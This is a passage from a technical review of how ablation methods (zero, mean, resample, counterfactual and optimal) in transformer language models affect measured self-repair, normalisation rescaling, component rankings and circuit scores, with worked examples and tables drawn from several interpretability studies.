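before accounting for the lost direct effect. If the right token has a logit of 10 and its closest rival has 8, a ratio of 1.02 adds 0.2 to the right token's logit but only 0.04 to its lead. A study that tracks a single logit will therefore tend to record more repair from normalisation than one that tracks the difference between two plausible answers. Centring the logits, as Rushing and Nanda do, removes a shift common to all tokens but doesn't remove this rescaling.

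### Why an ablation shrinks the stream

The normalisation scale is proportional to the length of the residual stream, so the ratio exceeds 1 whenever an ablation shortens the stream. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the stream gets shorter because the outputs of different components are often correlated. A head's output tends to point in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it noticeably shortens the stream. An output from unrelated text is unlikely to line up with the stream as well, so inserting it does not restore the lost length.

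The same geometry suggests why the three methods differ. Let $h$ be the output of a last-layer head and $u$ the rest of the final stream. The squared length of the whole stream is

$$\|u + h\|^2 = \|u\|^2 + 2\,u\cdot h + \|h\|^2$$

Zero ablation removes the last two terms. Resample ablation removes them too, but adds $2\,u\cdot h' + \|h'\|^2$ for the new output $h'$. Even if $h'$ points in an unrelated direction, the $\|h'\|^2$ term replaces some of what was removed.

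Mean ablation inserts $\mu$, the average of these outputs. If both methods use the same reference distribution, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|u + h'\|^2 = \|u + \mu\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|h' - \mu\|^2$$

The residual stream's average squared length is therefore at least as large under resample ablation as under mean ablation, and the difference is the variance of the head's output. Mean ablation also leaves a longer stream than zero ablation, unless the head's average output points far enough against the rest of the stream.

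In an invented example, the rest of the stream has length 10, the head's output has length 2, and $u\cdot h = 2$. The mean output has length 1, the resampled output has length 2, and both are at right angles to the rest of the stream. As before, the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the replacements have no direct effect.

| Method | Squared length after ablation | $S/S'$ | Change in the logit | Self-repair |
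|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 100 | 1.039 | −0.13 | 0.37 |
| Mean | 101 | 1.034 | −0.18 | 0.32 |
| Resample | 104 | 1.019 | −0.32 | 0.18 |

The squared length was 108 before the ablation. The head appears about 75% repaired under zero ablation and 36% repaired under resample ablation, even though the same direct effect is lost in both cases and no later component responds in either.

### The three methods on the same heads

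Rushing and Nanda measured the scale before and after ablating L11H2, a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M. As in their survey of single heads, they kept the 2% of tokens on which the head had the highest direct effect.

| Method | Share of selected tokens on which $S/S'$ exceeded 1 |
|---|---|
| Resample ablation | 90.66% |
| Mean ablation | 98.75% |
| Zero ablation | 100% |

These percentages measure how often the stream shrank, not by how much. Their order matches what the geometry suggests, but even resample ablation shrank the stream on about nine tokens in ten, so using a natural activation does not prevent this kind of repair.

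Rushing and Nanda chose L11H2 because it shows the phenomenon well, and they chose tokens on which the head's output is especially likely to line up with the rest of the stream. Both choices probably make the effect look stronger than usual. They also plotted the change in the stream's length for L11H0, another last-layer head in the same model, without selecting tokens by direct effect. Zero ablation again had the largest effect. They remark that ablating a last-layer head can shorten the stream by around 5%, which they find unsurprising because earlier work had found that the stream grows exponentially from layer to layer. In the example with a logit of 10, a 5% reduction in length was enough to offset the whole loss of 0.5.

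Another of Rushing and Nanda's plots compares how the correct token's logit changes under the three methods. Zero ablation raised this logit on some tokens even though the head's direct effect on it was positive. Someone who relied on zero ablation alone might conclude that the head was harmful on those tokens. Only the final normalisation could have caused the rise, because the head is in the last layer and the model runs attention and MLP layers in parallel. They call the head L11H10 in the text but L11H0 in the caption, so it is unclear which they ablated. They selected this head, too, because it illustrates the point well.

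In GPT-2 small, zero ablation had a more extreme effect on the scale than the other methods for head L11H3, but all three changed the scale by similar amounts for another last-layer head, which Rushing and Nanda call L11H11 in the text and L11H10 in the caption. This may be because the second head writes very little on most text. Its mean output and most of its resampled outputs would then be close to zero, so all three methods would insert nearly the same vector.

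These comparisons cover only a few last-layer heads in two small models. They show that the ablation method can change the result substantially, but not by how much on average. Rushing and Nanda used only resample ablation in their wider survey of single heads in seven models.

### How much each part of the model repairs

For heads before the last layer, later components can respond as well. Rushing and Nanda therefore divide the repair into three parts:

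$$\text{self-repair} = \sum_{h} \Delta\text{DE}_h + \sum_{m} \Delta\text{DE}_m + \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{LayerNorm}}$$

Rushing and Nanda sum the changes in direct effect over all later attention heads, and separately over all later MLP layers, measuring each change with the original normalisation scale. They subtract both sums from the total repair and attribute the remainder to the final normalisation. This remainder includes the rescaling of the original logit and of every change in the components' direct effects.

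Suppose again that the logit is 10 and ablating the head removes a direct effect of 0.5. Later heads add 0.05, later MLP layers add 0.10, and the ratio of the scales is 1.02. With the original scale, the logit would be 10 − 0.5 + 0.15 = 9.65. Multiplying by 1.02 gives about 9.84, so the logit falls by 0.16 instead of 0.5.

| Source of the repair | Amount | Share of the lost direct effect | Share of the total repair |
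|---|---|---|---|
| Later heads | 0.05 | 10% | 15% |
| Later MLP layers | 0.10 | 20% | 29% |
| Final normalisation | 0.19 | 39% | 56% |
| Total | 0.34 | 69% | 100% |

In this example, more than half of the repair happens without any later component changing its output. However, the calculation counts only the last normalisation step separately. If a smaller residual stream makes a middle layer respond more strongly through the normalisation at its own input, the calculation credits the extra response to that layer.

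Rushing and Nanda showed the normalisation scale's effect more directly by ablating a head and holding every later component at its original output. Letting the scale change restored a noticeable part of the logit, compared with freezing it as well. They had expected attention heads and MLP layers to produce nearly all the repair.

### The 30% estimate

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, on average across many layers of most of the models they tested. They calculated the figure with resample ablation, in three steps:

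1. For each head, select the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect is highest.
2. On each token, divide the repair from normalisation by the head's original direct effect, and count any result below 0% as 0% and any result above 100% as 100%.
3. Average the results.

The limits in the second step are necessary because the raw percentages are too extreme to interpret, but they also change the average. Suppose the percentages on four tokens are 300%, 20%, −40% and −280%, which average zero. The limits change them to 100%, 20%, 0% and 0%, which average 30%. The same 30% could also come from a repair of about 30% on every token, so the average doesn't show whether repair is steady or is large on some tokens and absent or reversed on others.

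Rushing and Nanda acknowledge this and suggest that the figure might partly mean that normalisation restores more than the head's entire direct effect in 30% of cases. They treat the figure as evidence that the mechanism exists and matters, not as a precise measurement.

They also describe the figure inconsistently, as a share of the head's direct effect where they explain the calculation, but as a share of the self-repair in their list of findings and their discussion. Only the first description fits the calculation. The two shares can differ considerably. In the worked example, normalisation restored 39% of the direct effect but supplied 56% of the repair.

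This weakens one of their conclusions. They argue that other mechanisms must matter because normalisation explains only up to around 30% of self-repair on average. But if a model restored half of a head's direct effect, and normalisation restored 30% of the direct effect, then normalisation would account for 60% of the self-repair. Their separate evidence that individual neurons change after an ablation supports the existence of other mechanisms better than this percentage does.

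There is no matching estimate for mean or zero ablation. The results for L11H2 suggest that normalisation would often contribute more under those methods, but the similar results for one head in GPT-2 small show that this needn't hold for every head.

### Later estimates of the normalisation share

Two later studies found smaller contributions from normalisation, but they measured something different. Gupta and colleagues zero-ablated the heads in GPT-2 XL that retrieve the right name in the task with two names. They divided the repair into weaker suppression by copy suppression heads, changes in all other components, and the final normalisation. With ten heads ablated, the model restored 0.97 of the right name's lead over the wrong one. Weaker suppression supplied 0.32 and the other components 0.51, which leaves about 0.14, or roughly a seventh of the repair, for normalisation. Normalisation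 never contributed more than 0.21, and its contribution became slightly negative once they ablated more than about 140 heads.

That seems small for zero ablation, but Gupta and colleagues measured how far one name's logit exceeded another's. This lead was only about 4.6 in the intact model, judging from their report that a suppression of 0.41 was about 9% of it. If other changes had left a lead of 4, a ratio of 1.05 would add just 0.2. Their result is therefore compatible with a much larger effect on a single logit.

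Ahmad and colleagues found an even smaller share in their true-or-false test. In each of three models, they changed the signal and measured how much of a later neuron's response normalisation could explain. It explained at most 4.5%, and at most 0.6% when they replaced the signal with its natural value from the opposite statement.

Their main argument is that the normalisation scale is always positive, so changing it can make a contribution larger or smaller but can't change its sign. Yet as they pushed the signal further, the later neurons went from opposing the right verdict to supporting it. Rescaling alone also can't explain head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, whose effect changed sign when Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers.

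However, Ahmad and colleagues inserted an opposite signal instead of deleting the original. At low strength, this tends to shorten the stream because the inserted signal opposes what the stream already contains. As the inserted signal grows, its own length begins to dominate, and the stream gets longer again. In Qwen2.5-7B, the strongest signal on true statements lengthened the stream enough to reduce every fixed contribution by about 11%. Ahmad and colleagues therefore caution that their result does not carry over to ablations that delete a signal, and recommend freezing the scale for those.

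### How to reduce the effect

Rushing and Nanda think off-distribution activations are probably hard to avoid in any ablation. They suggest three ways to limit how far an experiment moves the model from its ordinary states.

The easiest change is to avoid zero ablation, which tends to shorten the residual stream most. Avoiding it reduces the effect of normalisation but doesn't remove it, as the resample ablation results for L11H2 show.

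Freezing the normalisation scale means saving the scale at each token in the intact run and using the saved value in the ablated run. For a last-layer head, the formula then has $S' = S$, so the change in the logit equals the change in the direct effect. The measured repair is therefore zero, as it should be when no later component can respond.

Gong and colleagues applied this check to their zero-ablation search for backup name movers in GPT-2 small. Freezing the scale should have improved the results if rescaling made unrelated heads look like backups, and worsened them if rescaling created the signal from the known backups. The score for identifying the known backups rose from 0.941 to 0.983 with the scale frozen, and to 0.978 with the whole normalisation step frozen. So normalisation slightly obscured the backups here and did not create their signal. The test concerns which heads respond,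 and doesn't measure how much of the lost logit they restore.

Whether to freeze the scale depends on the purpose of the experiment. Someone who plans to remove a head permanently needs to measure performance with the new scale, because the smaller model will rescale its stream too. A researcher who wants to know whether another head has taken over should freeze the scale or report the result both ways. Freezing the normalisation before every later layer may cause a new problem, because those layers would then receive inputs of an unusual size.

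Ordinary ablation changes a head's output for every later component at once. Path patching, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues described in 2023, changes it only along a chosen route. For example, a researcher could let one later head read the replacement while all other components still read the original output. If that later head then contributes more to the right answer, the cause must be the change in its input from the first head, not a change in some component between them. The remaining components receive a nearly normal residual stream. But each experiment shows only one part of the response, so the researcher may have to test many paths to learn how the whole model compensates.

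### Comparisons since 2024

No study published since 2024 appears to have measured self-repair under zero, mean and resample ablation on the same heads and tokens. Ahmad and colleagues come closest. They place the three methods on one scale by how far each moves a signal, but do not measure self-repair under all three.

The scale is the $\lambda$ introduced earlier, which is 1 when the signal is intact and −1 when it is fully reversed. If a neuron outputs $a(x)$ on a statement and $a(x')$ on the matching statement with the opposite answer, and $m$ is the midpoint of these values, then replacing its output with $v$ gives

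$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a(x') - a(x)}$$

Suppose a neuron outputs 6 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false one, so $m = 4$. A later unit again counteracts the signal with a slope of −0.3. The table gives the change in the later unit's contribution to the correct verdict, assuming its response stays linear.

| Replacement | $\lambda$ on the true statement | Change | $\lambda$ on the false statement | Change |
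|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (4) | 0 | +0.3 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Resample, same answer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Resample, opposite answer | −1 | +0.6 | −1 | +0.6 |
| Zero | −2 | +0.9 | 2 | −0.3 |

If true and false statements are equally common in the reference distribution, resample ablation gives the same average compensation as mean ablation, 0.3, but individual draws give either 0 or 0.6. Zero ablation pushes the signal beyond full reversal on the true statement. On the false statement, it strengthens the original signal, because 0 is further from 6 than 2 is. The later unit then opposes the right verdict more than before, so compensation is negative. The figures for zero ablation are extrapolations, since Ahmad and colleagues found that real responses level off when $\lambda$ is outside the range from −1 to 1.

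In the measurements, this variation was large enough to matter. Mean ablation was close to neutral on average, but $|\lambda|$ reached 5.1 for some pairs of statements. Such large values occur when a neuron gives nearly the same output on both statements, because the formula then divides by a very small number. With resampling from a balanced set of true and false statements, the variance of $\lambda$ ranged from 1.35 to 2.48 across neurons.

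Resampling from general text may behave more like zero ablation. If a neuron responds mainly to statements that are true or false, its average output on other text may be near zero. Ahmad and colleagues calculate that such a replacement would move the signal as far as zero ablation on average, with random variation. This is another reason the measured compensation depends on the reference distribution.

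The method can also affect two heads with the same role differently. For the task with two names in GPT-2 small, Ahmad and colleagues calculated the value of $\lambda$ to which mean ablation would move heads 9.6 and 9.9, two of the main name movers (heads that copy names). The median was almost exactly 0 for both heads. But $\lambda$ was outside the range from −1 to 1, where they found a linear response, on 40% of prompt pairs for head 9.6, compared with 8% for head 9.9.

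## Do the ablation methods agree on which components matter?

The methods agree fairly well on which components matter, though zero ablation is the main exception. They disagree widely on how much each component matters. In GPT-2 small, resampling a typical component's output does more than five times as much damage as replacing it with the least harmful constant. So a component can look important under one method and nearly dispensable under another, whether or not later components compensate for its loss.

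### Redundancy and self-repair

Researchers often call a component redundant if the model does almost as well without it. That judgement depends only on the total effect, so it changes whenever a different ablation method changes the total effect. Self-repair also depends on the direct effect. Suppose ablating either of two heads lowers the correct token's logit by 0.1. One head has a direct effect of 0.1, and nothing compensates for its loss. The other has a direct effect of 1.0, and later components restore 0.9. The two heads look equally redundant, but self-repair occurs only when the second is ablated.

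An ablation method that does less damage has not necessarily triggered more repair. Its replacement activation may have favoured the right token directly, or it may have disrupted the later layers less. Studies that compare methods mostly measure damage to the model's predictions or accuracy, which can't distinguish between these explanations.

### The least harmful constant

Li and Janson designed optimal ablation to measure how well the model could have done on a task without a given component, keeping the rest of the model unchanged and using a replacement that carries no information about the prompt. If one such replacement does more damage than another, missing information can't explain the difference, because both remove everything the component carried about the prompt. Li and Janson therefore measure a component's importance by the smallest damage any such replacement can do.

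Let $D(x, v)$ be the damage to the model's predictions on prompt $x$ when the component's output is $v$. Li and Janson measure it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the ablated and intact models give identical probabilities and grows as they move apart. The average damage over the task's prompts is

$$g(v) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,[D(x, v)]$$

and optimal ablation inserts the constant that minimises it:

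$$a^* = \arg\min_v\ g(v)$$

The ablated model is compared with the intact model's predictions rather than with the right answers. A part of a model may slightly hurt its performance on one task while helping on others, so removing that part could improve its score on that task. But no ablation can improve the match with the intact model's predictions, because the intact model already matches them exactly.

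The proof that no total ablation does less damage is short. Suppose a method inserts a random vector $V$ that is independent of the prompt. For any particular value of $V$, the prompts are distributed as before, so the average damage is $g(V)$. By definition, $g(V)$ is never less than $g(a^*)$. Averaging over the possible values of $V$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_V\,[g(V)] \ \ge\ g(a^*)$$

For example, if a method chooses at random among three vectors with average damage of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, its expected damage is 0.5, so always inserting the first vector would do less damage. Zero and mean ablation are the special cases in which the inserted vector $V$ is always the same, and in resample ablation $V$ is the component's output on another text. The proof doesn't cover counterfactual ablation, because its replacement depends on the prompt.

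There is no formula for $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the component's mean output and adjust it by gradient descent. For an attention head, they search only among vectors the head could write to the residual stream. They fit a separate constant for each token position up to the length of the shortest prompt and one shared constant for all later positions. If the search doesn't reach the true minimum, the result overstates the least possible damage.

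### Six methods on the same components

Li and Janson compared six ablation methods on the task with two names, ablating each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers one at a time. One method, counterfactual mean ablation, replaces a component's output with its average over prompts with different names, as Wang and colleagues had done.

| Method | Average damage | Optimal damage as a share of this method's (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
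|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, replacing the output with the best constant does only 17.7% of the damage that resampling does. The other 82.3% of the resampling damage can't come from losing information about the prompt, since the constant carries none either. Li and Janson attribute it to spoofing, where the replacement carries misleading information, and conclude that the standard methods mostly measure spoofing instead of the component's importance.

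A rank correlation of 1 would mean that two methods rank all the components in the same order. Zero ablation has the lowest correlation with counterfactual ablation, at 0.590, and optimal ablation has the highest. Mean and resample ablation both correlate with counterfactual ablation at about 0.83 even though they do different amounts of damage, so a change in overall damage doesn't necessarily change the ranking much. However, the two methods may still differ in which components they misplace.

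Counterfactual ablation is not a neutral standard either. Li and Janson choose it because matched prompts share most of their words, which limits conflicts between the replacement and the rest of the model, although they argue that it still causes some spoofing. The correlation of 0.907 therefore shows that optimal ablation ranks components much like the earlier method they consider best, but doesn't show that this ranking is correct.

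For the median component, optimal damage is 88.9% of counterfactual damage, so the two methods nearly agree. Averaged over all components, however, it is only about 12%. A minority of components must account for most of the gap, and counterfactually ablating them must do a lot of damage. Researchers are most likely to study these components.

### Why resampling does more damage than the mean

An activation taken from another input can do more harm than an average activation because it gives the model specific information about the wrong text. Li and Janson illustrate this with a classifier that relies entirely on one component to distinguish two inputs. Without that component's information, the classifier could reasonably give each label a probability of 50%. If the component's activation is replaced with the one from the other input, the classifier confidently predicts the wrong label instead.

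In their example the classifier is completely certain, so the damage from a wrong replacement is infinite. Suppose instead that it assigns the right label a probability of 99% and that the two inputs are equally common. Hedging then does damage of about 0.64 on every input. Resampling does no damage when it draws the same input and about 4.5 when it draws the other, for an average of about 2.25. That is more than three times the damage from hedging, even though resampling always uses an output the component really produces.

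Whether mean ablation makes a model hedge depends on the computation after the ablated component. Li and Janson show that the mean is the constant with the lowest expected squared error if the model's output depends linearly on the component and the strength of this dependence is unrelated to the component's value. In that case, resampling has exactly twice the expected squared error of the mean, for the same reason that a resampled output's average squared distance from the original is twice that of the mean.

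The results in GPT-2 small are close to this for the median component. Dividing 33.0% by 17.7% suggests that resampling does about 1.9 times as much damage as using the mean, though this is only an estimate because both figures are medians of ratios. But the linear account also implies that the mean is the best constant to use, and the best constant does only a third as much damage as the mean. Later layers must therefore respond to the mean in a way that the linear account leaves out.

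Differences in sentence structure may add to the damage from resampling. The prompts come from several templates of different lengths, and Li and Janson copy replacement outputs position by position, so a head's output at a verb may replace its output at a name. Counterfactual ablation avoids this problem because it changes only the names in the sentence.

### Replacing neurons with their usual values

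Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, 2024) compared resample ablation with ablation to constant values in four other models. They also introduced peak ablation, which sets a neuron to its most common value. A neuron here is one coordinate of an attention head's output before the head's last matrix multiplication. They expected ablation to do harm by removing information and adding noise, with less noise when the replacement value is close to the neuron's usual level.

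The experiment ablated randomly chosen neurons, 10% at a time, until none were left intact. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions with half the neurons ablated, for Mistral 7B, which predicts the next token, and RoBERTa Large, which fills in missing words.

| Replacement | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa Large |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 60.1 | 73.0 |
| Peak | 51.3 | 52.6 |
| Mean | 49.7 | 51.1 |
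| Zero | 48.0 | 48.7 |
| Output on random characters | 27.0 | 18.6 |
| Output on random tokens | 26.1 | 24.8 |
| Output on generated text | 17.9 | 16.1 |

The three constants give similar results because most of these neurons have values spread symmetrically around zero, so the peak, the mean and zero nearly coincide. The choice of constant matters more for the minority of neurons whose values have a centre away from zero or two separate peaks. The values of whole components need not be symmetric around zero.

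Resampling did far more damage than any constant replacement, but Pochinkov and colleagues did not resample from ordinary text. They took their replacements from random characters, random tokens or model-generated text. The generated text is the closest to normal input, yet it did the most damage in both of these models. In OPT 1.3B, a third model, it did the least damage of the three sources. The results therefore give little support to the idea that more natural source text makes replacements less harmful.

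The ranking of methods can also change when more of the network is ablated. With 90% of RoBERTa's neurons ablated, random tokens gave a lower prediction loss than zeros (11.3 against 13.0) but fewer correct predictions (7.6% against 11.2%), so the least harmful method depends on the measure even within one experiment. In a vision model, Pochinkov and colleagues found no significant difference between the three constants, and the choice of neurons to ablate explained almost all of the variation.

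The study ablated neurons at random, so it did not test whether the methods agree on which neurons matter most. It is better evidence about how much damage ablation does than about how neurons rank in importance.

### Can an optimised constant switch on a backup?

The least harmful constant may be far from any output that the head produces on real text, even if it is restricted to vectors that the head could write. Gradient descent optimizes the constant only to reduce damage, and one way to do that is to activate a later component that can compensate for the ablated head.

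Adding a threshold to the earlier example shows how this can happen. The component again outputs 1 on half of all inputs and 3 on the other half, but the model now returns that number. A backup gets the same number from another source but adds it only if the component outputs less than 1, which never happens in an ordinary run. Damage is the squared difference between the ablated and intact models' answers.

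| Replacement | Answer when it should be 1 | Answer when it should be 3 | Average damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (2) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Resample (1 or 3) | 1 or 3 | 1 or 3 | 2 |
| Zero | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Optimal (0) | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The search selects 0 because that value activates the backup and adds nothing of its own. Optimal ablation then gives the component an importance of 0. This correctly measures how well the model could do without the component, but it doesn't mean that the component is unused in ordinary runs, where it supplies every answer.

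Li and Janson attribute the whole gap between the mean and the optimal constant to spoofing. In this example, though, the mean does damage of 1 because the model loses the information about which number to return and the backup stays off. They could reply that a value of 2 is spoofing because it falsely signals to the backup that the component still works. This fits their definition, but it extends "spoofing" to cover the failure to activate a dormant backup, which is a different problem from inserting the wrong name.

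Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation may activate mechanisms the model did not previously use for the task. They doubt this is common for complex tasks, because keeping many dormant mechanisms would waste computation. That argument is hard to apply to their main test, because GPT-2 small has backup name movers that an optimised constant could activate.

Researchers could check this by measuring the direct effects of the later heads under each method. If the backup name movers contribute more when the ablated output is replaced with the optimal constant than with a resampled output, part of the low damage comes from compensation. If they contribute about the same or less, the case for Li and Janson's interpretation is stronger.

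### Scores for whole circuits

The choice of method has larger consequences when researchers test an entire circuit. They usually keep the circuit's components, ablate everything else, and measure how well the remaining model reproduces the original behaviour. For the task with two names, Miller and colleagues describe the usual score as

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{right name's lead in the ablated model}}{\text{right name's lead in the intact model}}$$

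If the lead is 3.56 in the intact model and 2.67 with everything outside the circuit ablated, the circuit scores 75%. A score can exceed 100% if the ablated components include some that normally suppress the right name.

Miller and colleagues found that such scores are highly sensitive to apparently minor choices. Besides the replacement value, researchers must choose how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate whole components or single connections, and which token positions to change. They also choose whether to remove information from an intact run or restore it to a corrupted one, and whether to change the circuit or everything outside it. No two of the seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues list made all these choices the same way.

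Ablating the connections outside a circuit, as well as the components outside it, is a stricter test of the circuit than ablating the components alone. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole components. Every head in the circuit could therefore still receive the original output of every earlier head in the circuit, even through connections that their explanation did not include.

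Li and Janson also compared replacement values for whole circuits in GPT-2 small, this time ablating connections and searching for the best circuits separately for each method. When they kept 1,000 of the model's 32,491 connections, optimal ablation did 32% less damage than counterfactual ablation, 62% less than mean ablation and 88% less than resample ablation. Resample ablation therefore did about three times as much damage as mean ablation, compared with about 1.4 times on average in their test of single components. The gap between the two methods was wider when they ablated most of the model.

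The ablation method also affects how circuits that researchers found by hand compare with other circuits. On the task with two names, the best circuit of the same size did 29% less damage than the hand-made one under optimal ablation. Under the other methods, even smaller circuits did 84% to 85% less damage than the hand-made one. Li and Janson see this as evidence for optimal ablation, since researchers who studied the model carefully should have found most of the important connections.

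That argument assumes that the hand-made circuit is nearly right, which the test is partly meant to establish. Optimal ablation also has more freedom to improve a score because it fits constants for all the components with ablated connections at once. Those constants may make up for connections that the circuit wrongly omits. A good score then shows that the circuit can perform the task when the rest of the model supplies well-chosen constants.

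### Other cases of agreement and disagreement

Li and Janson found another disagreement while looking for the layers of GPT-2 XL that recall facts. They removed the subject of a sentence, such as "the Eiffel Tower", by changing the vectors that represent its tokens. Then they restored the original outputs of five neighbouring attention layers at the last token and measured how much of the right answer's lost probability this recovered.

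| Attention layers restored | Subject removed with random noise | Subject removed with an optimised constant |
|---|---|---|
| Most effective group | 20.2% | 42.6% |
| Groups centred on layers 15 to 23 (average) | 7.0% | 1.7% |

With noise, many layers each seem to help a little, while with the optimised constant, the help seems to come from a few late layers. One possible reason is that noise leaves some of the subject's information in the prompt. The right answer had an average probability of 30.6% in the intact model, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant. Fitting the constant to this task may also increase the contrast between layers.

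Zero and mean ablation can disagree about whether a head matters. In a small 2026 experiment on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, setting one attention head's output to zero reduced the activity of a feature that responds to repeated words by 57%, while replacing the output with its mean increased the feature's activity by 7%. This may be because the feature depends on a constant part of the head's output, which the mean preserves. Ablating a different head reduced another feature's activity by about 30% under both methods. The experiment did not test resample ablation, and it measured effects on features inside the model, not on the model's predictions.

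The ablation methods can agree much more closely on whole circuits. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied circuits for six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They found the circuits with two attribution methods, which use gradients to estimate a component's importance without ablating it. In each model, they then ablated each task's circuit, once with zeros and once with means, and measured how much accuracy fell on each of the six tasks.

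Across the 180 resulting combinations, the accuracy losses under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97 for circuits of attention heads and MLP layers. For circuits of individual neurons, the correlation was 0.86 with one attribution method and 0.80 with the other. Li and Subramani's main conclusions held under both ablation methods. For example, ablating a task's own circuit of heads and MLP layers did about as much harm as ablating another task's circuit.

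This agreement is compatible with the differences in GPT-2 small. Li and Subramani removed the same preselected circuits in both tests, and many of these contained dozens of components. Removing that much of a model may destroy its ability to do a task, whatever replaces the missing parts. Accuracy also measures only whether the top answer is right, so it misses many differences in the probabilities. Li and Subramani didn't test resample ablation, and their results don't show that zero and mean ablation rank single components in the same order.

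The components that Li and Subramani selected depended heavily on which attribution method they used. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components in both, divided by the number in at least one. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, while circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56 when both were found with the method that averages gradients over several steps. A researcher could therefore get consistent results from zero and mean ablation on a list of components that would have been very different with another attribution method.

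### Does each method answer a different question?

Miller and colleagues argue that the task a circuit must perform depends on the ablation used to test it. They therefore ask researchers to state precisely what they claim about a circuit, and do not recommend one method for every purpose. On this view, the methods give different results because each requires the circuit to perform a different task.

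| Method | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Zero | How the model performs if the component adds nothing |
| Mean | How it performs if the component's output no longer varies with the text |
| Resample | How it performs if the output varies as usual but doesn't match the prompt |
| Counterfactual | How it performs if the component carries one chosen piece of information from another prompt |
| Optimal | How well it can perform with the most helpful constant |

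This view explains disagreements that come from the reference distribution. Replacements from narrow texts remove different information than replacements from general texts, so it is not surprising when their results differ.

The claim that ablation methods disagree because they measure different things is less convincing when the methods remove the same information. In Li and Janson's test on single components, mean, resample and optimal ablation all used prompts from the same task and removed all information about the particular prompt from the component's output. Even so, average damage was 16 times as large under resample ablation as under optimal ablation. One could still say that the three methods measure different things, because the rest of the model reacts differently to each inserted vector. But that would be true of any two methods that disagree, so it doesn't explain the disagreement.

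The similar rankings also suggest that the methods partly measure the same thing, since mean, resample and optimal ablation all correlate at more than 0.8 with counterfactual ablation. Each result plausibly combines the effect of losing the information a component supplies, which the methods share, with the model's reaction to the replacement, which differs between methods. The shared part would keep the rankings similar even though the other part changes the sizes of the measured effects.

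The second part also affects estimates of self-repair. Resampling and mean ablation with the same texts remove the same direct effect on average, so if resampling lowers the right token's logit further, it must show less self-repair. Li and Janson's results do not establish that it lowers the logit further, because they measured damage to the model's predictions overall, not to a single logit. But their results make it risky to interpret lower self-repair under resampling as proof that mean ablation created an artificial backup, because the wrong information in a resampled output could produce the same difference.

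## Does similar correction occur when no component is ablated?

Similar correction also occurs when no component is ablated. In many recent language models, layers partly cancel the output of the layer before them, and in GPT-2 small one attention head suppresses earlier layers' predictions on ordinary text. Part of what ablation studies record as self-repair is therefore probably ordinary cancelling that shrinks when the component being cancelled is ablated. There is less evidence of correction without ablation for backup heads, which take over the task of predicting which of two names completes a sentence only after an intervention.

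Ahmad and colleagues point out that researchers found backup name movers, the Hydra effect and anti-erasure neurons by ablating part of a model and listing the other parts that changed. This method can't show whether those parts were already correcting earlier ones, but studying runs without ablation can. If a later part counteracts an earlier one on ordinary text, and does so more when the earlier output is stronger, then ablation doesn't create the response, and some compensation should appear whether researchers use zero, mean or resample ablation.

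### Neighbouring layers that partly cancel

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what different layers add to the residual stream, counting each attention layer and the MLP layer after it as one layer. They ran about 100,000 tokens through models from seven families and calculated the cosine similarity between each pair of layers' outputs. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

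In five model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the outputs of neighbouring layers pointed in partly opposite directions. Their similarity averaged about −0.2, with lows of about −0.4. The pattern was strongest in the first two thirds of each model. The outputs of layers further apart were mostly unrelated or pointed in similar directions.

At a similarity of −0.2, the next layer removes a fifth of the previous layer's output if both outputs have the same length, but two fifths if its own output is twice as long. Even −0.1 is unusual in a space with 4,096 dimensions, where the similarity of two random vectors typically differs from zero by only about 0.016. Real layer outputs are less spread out than random vectors, so Patrawala and colleagues also compared neighbouring layers' outputs on different tokens. The typical deviation was then about 0.033, so −0.1 is still three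 deviations from the average.

The models learn this behaviour during training. In OLMo 7B, neighbouring layers did not consistently oppose each other after 5% of training. By 21%, or about half a trillion tokens, layers in the middle of the network did, and the opposition later strengthened and spread. Two OLMo 2 models developed it similarly. The check used only about 500 tokens of text, although Patrawala and colleagues report that the choice of text made little difference beyond a certain length.

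Normalisation alone seems an unlikely explanation for the opposition between layers. A layer normally reads a rescaled stream, so its input doesn't show the length of the stream vector. The layer might therefore write too much, leaving the next layer to remove the excess. But the opposition persists in Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, which normalise a layer's output before adding it to the stream.

Most of the cancelling comes from MLP layers, whose outputs tend to oppose those of both the attention layer and the MLP layer before them. This resembles the erasure that McGrath and colleagues found in Chinchilla 7B, but they tracked the logit of one token, whereas cosine similarity covers the whole vector. A layer can therefore strongly oppose the layer before it without changing the correct token's logit.

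Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer writes several possible features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. For the token "202" in "1,808,202", one layer might write features for hundreds, thousands and millions, and the next might keep only the right one. They did not test this idea directly. It would explain how correction is useful in an ordinary forward pass, where a mechanism that only protects against ablation has no clear use.

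### Scaling a layer's output

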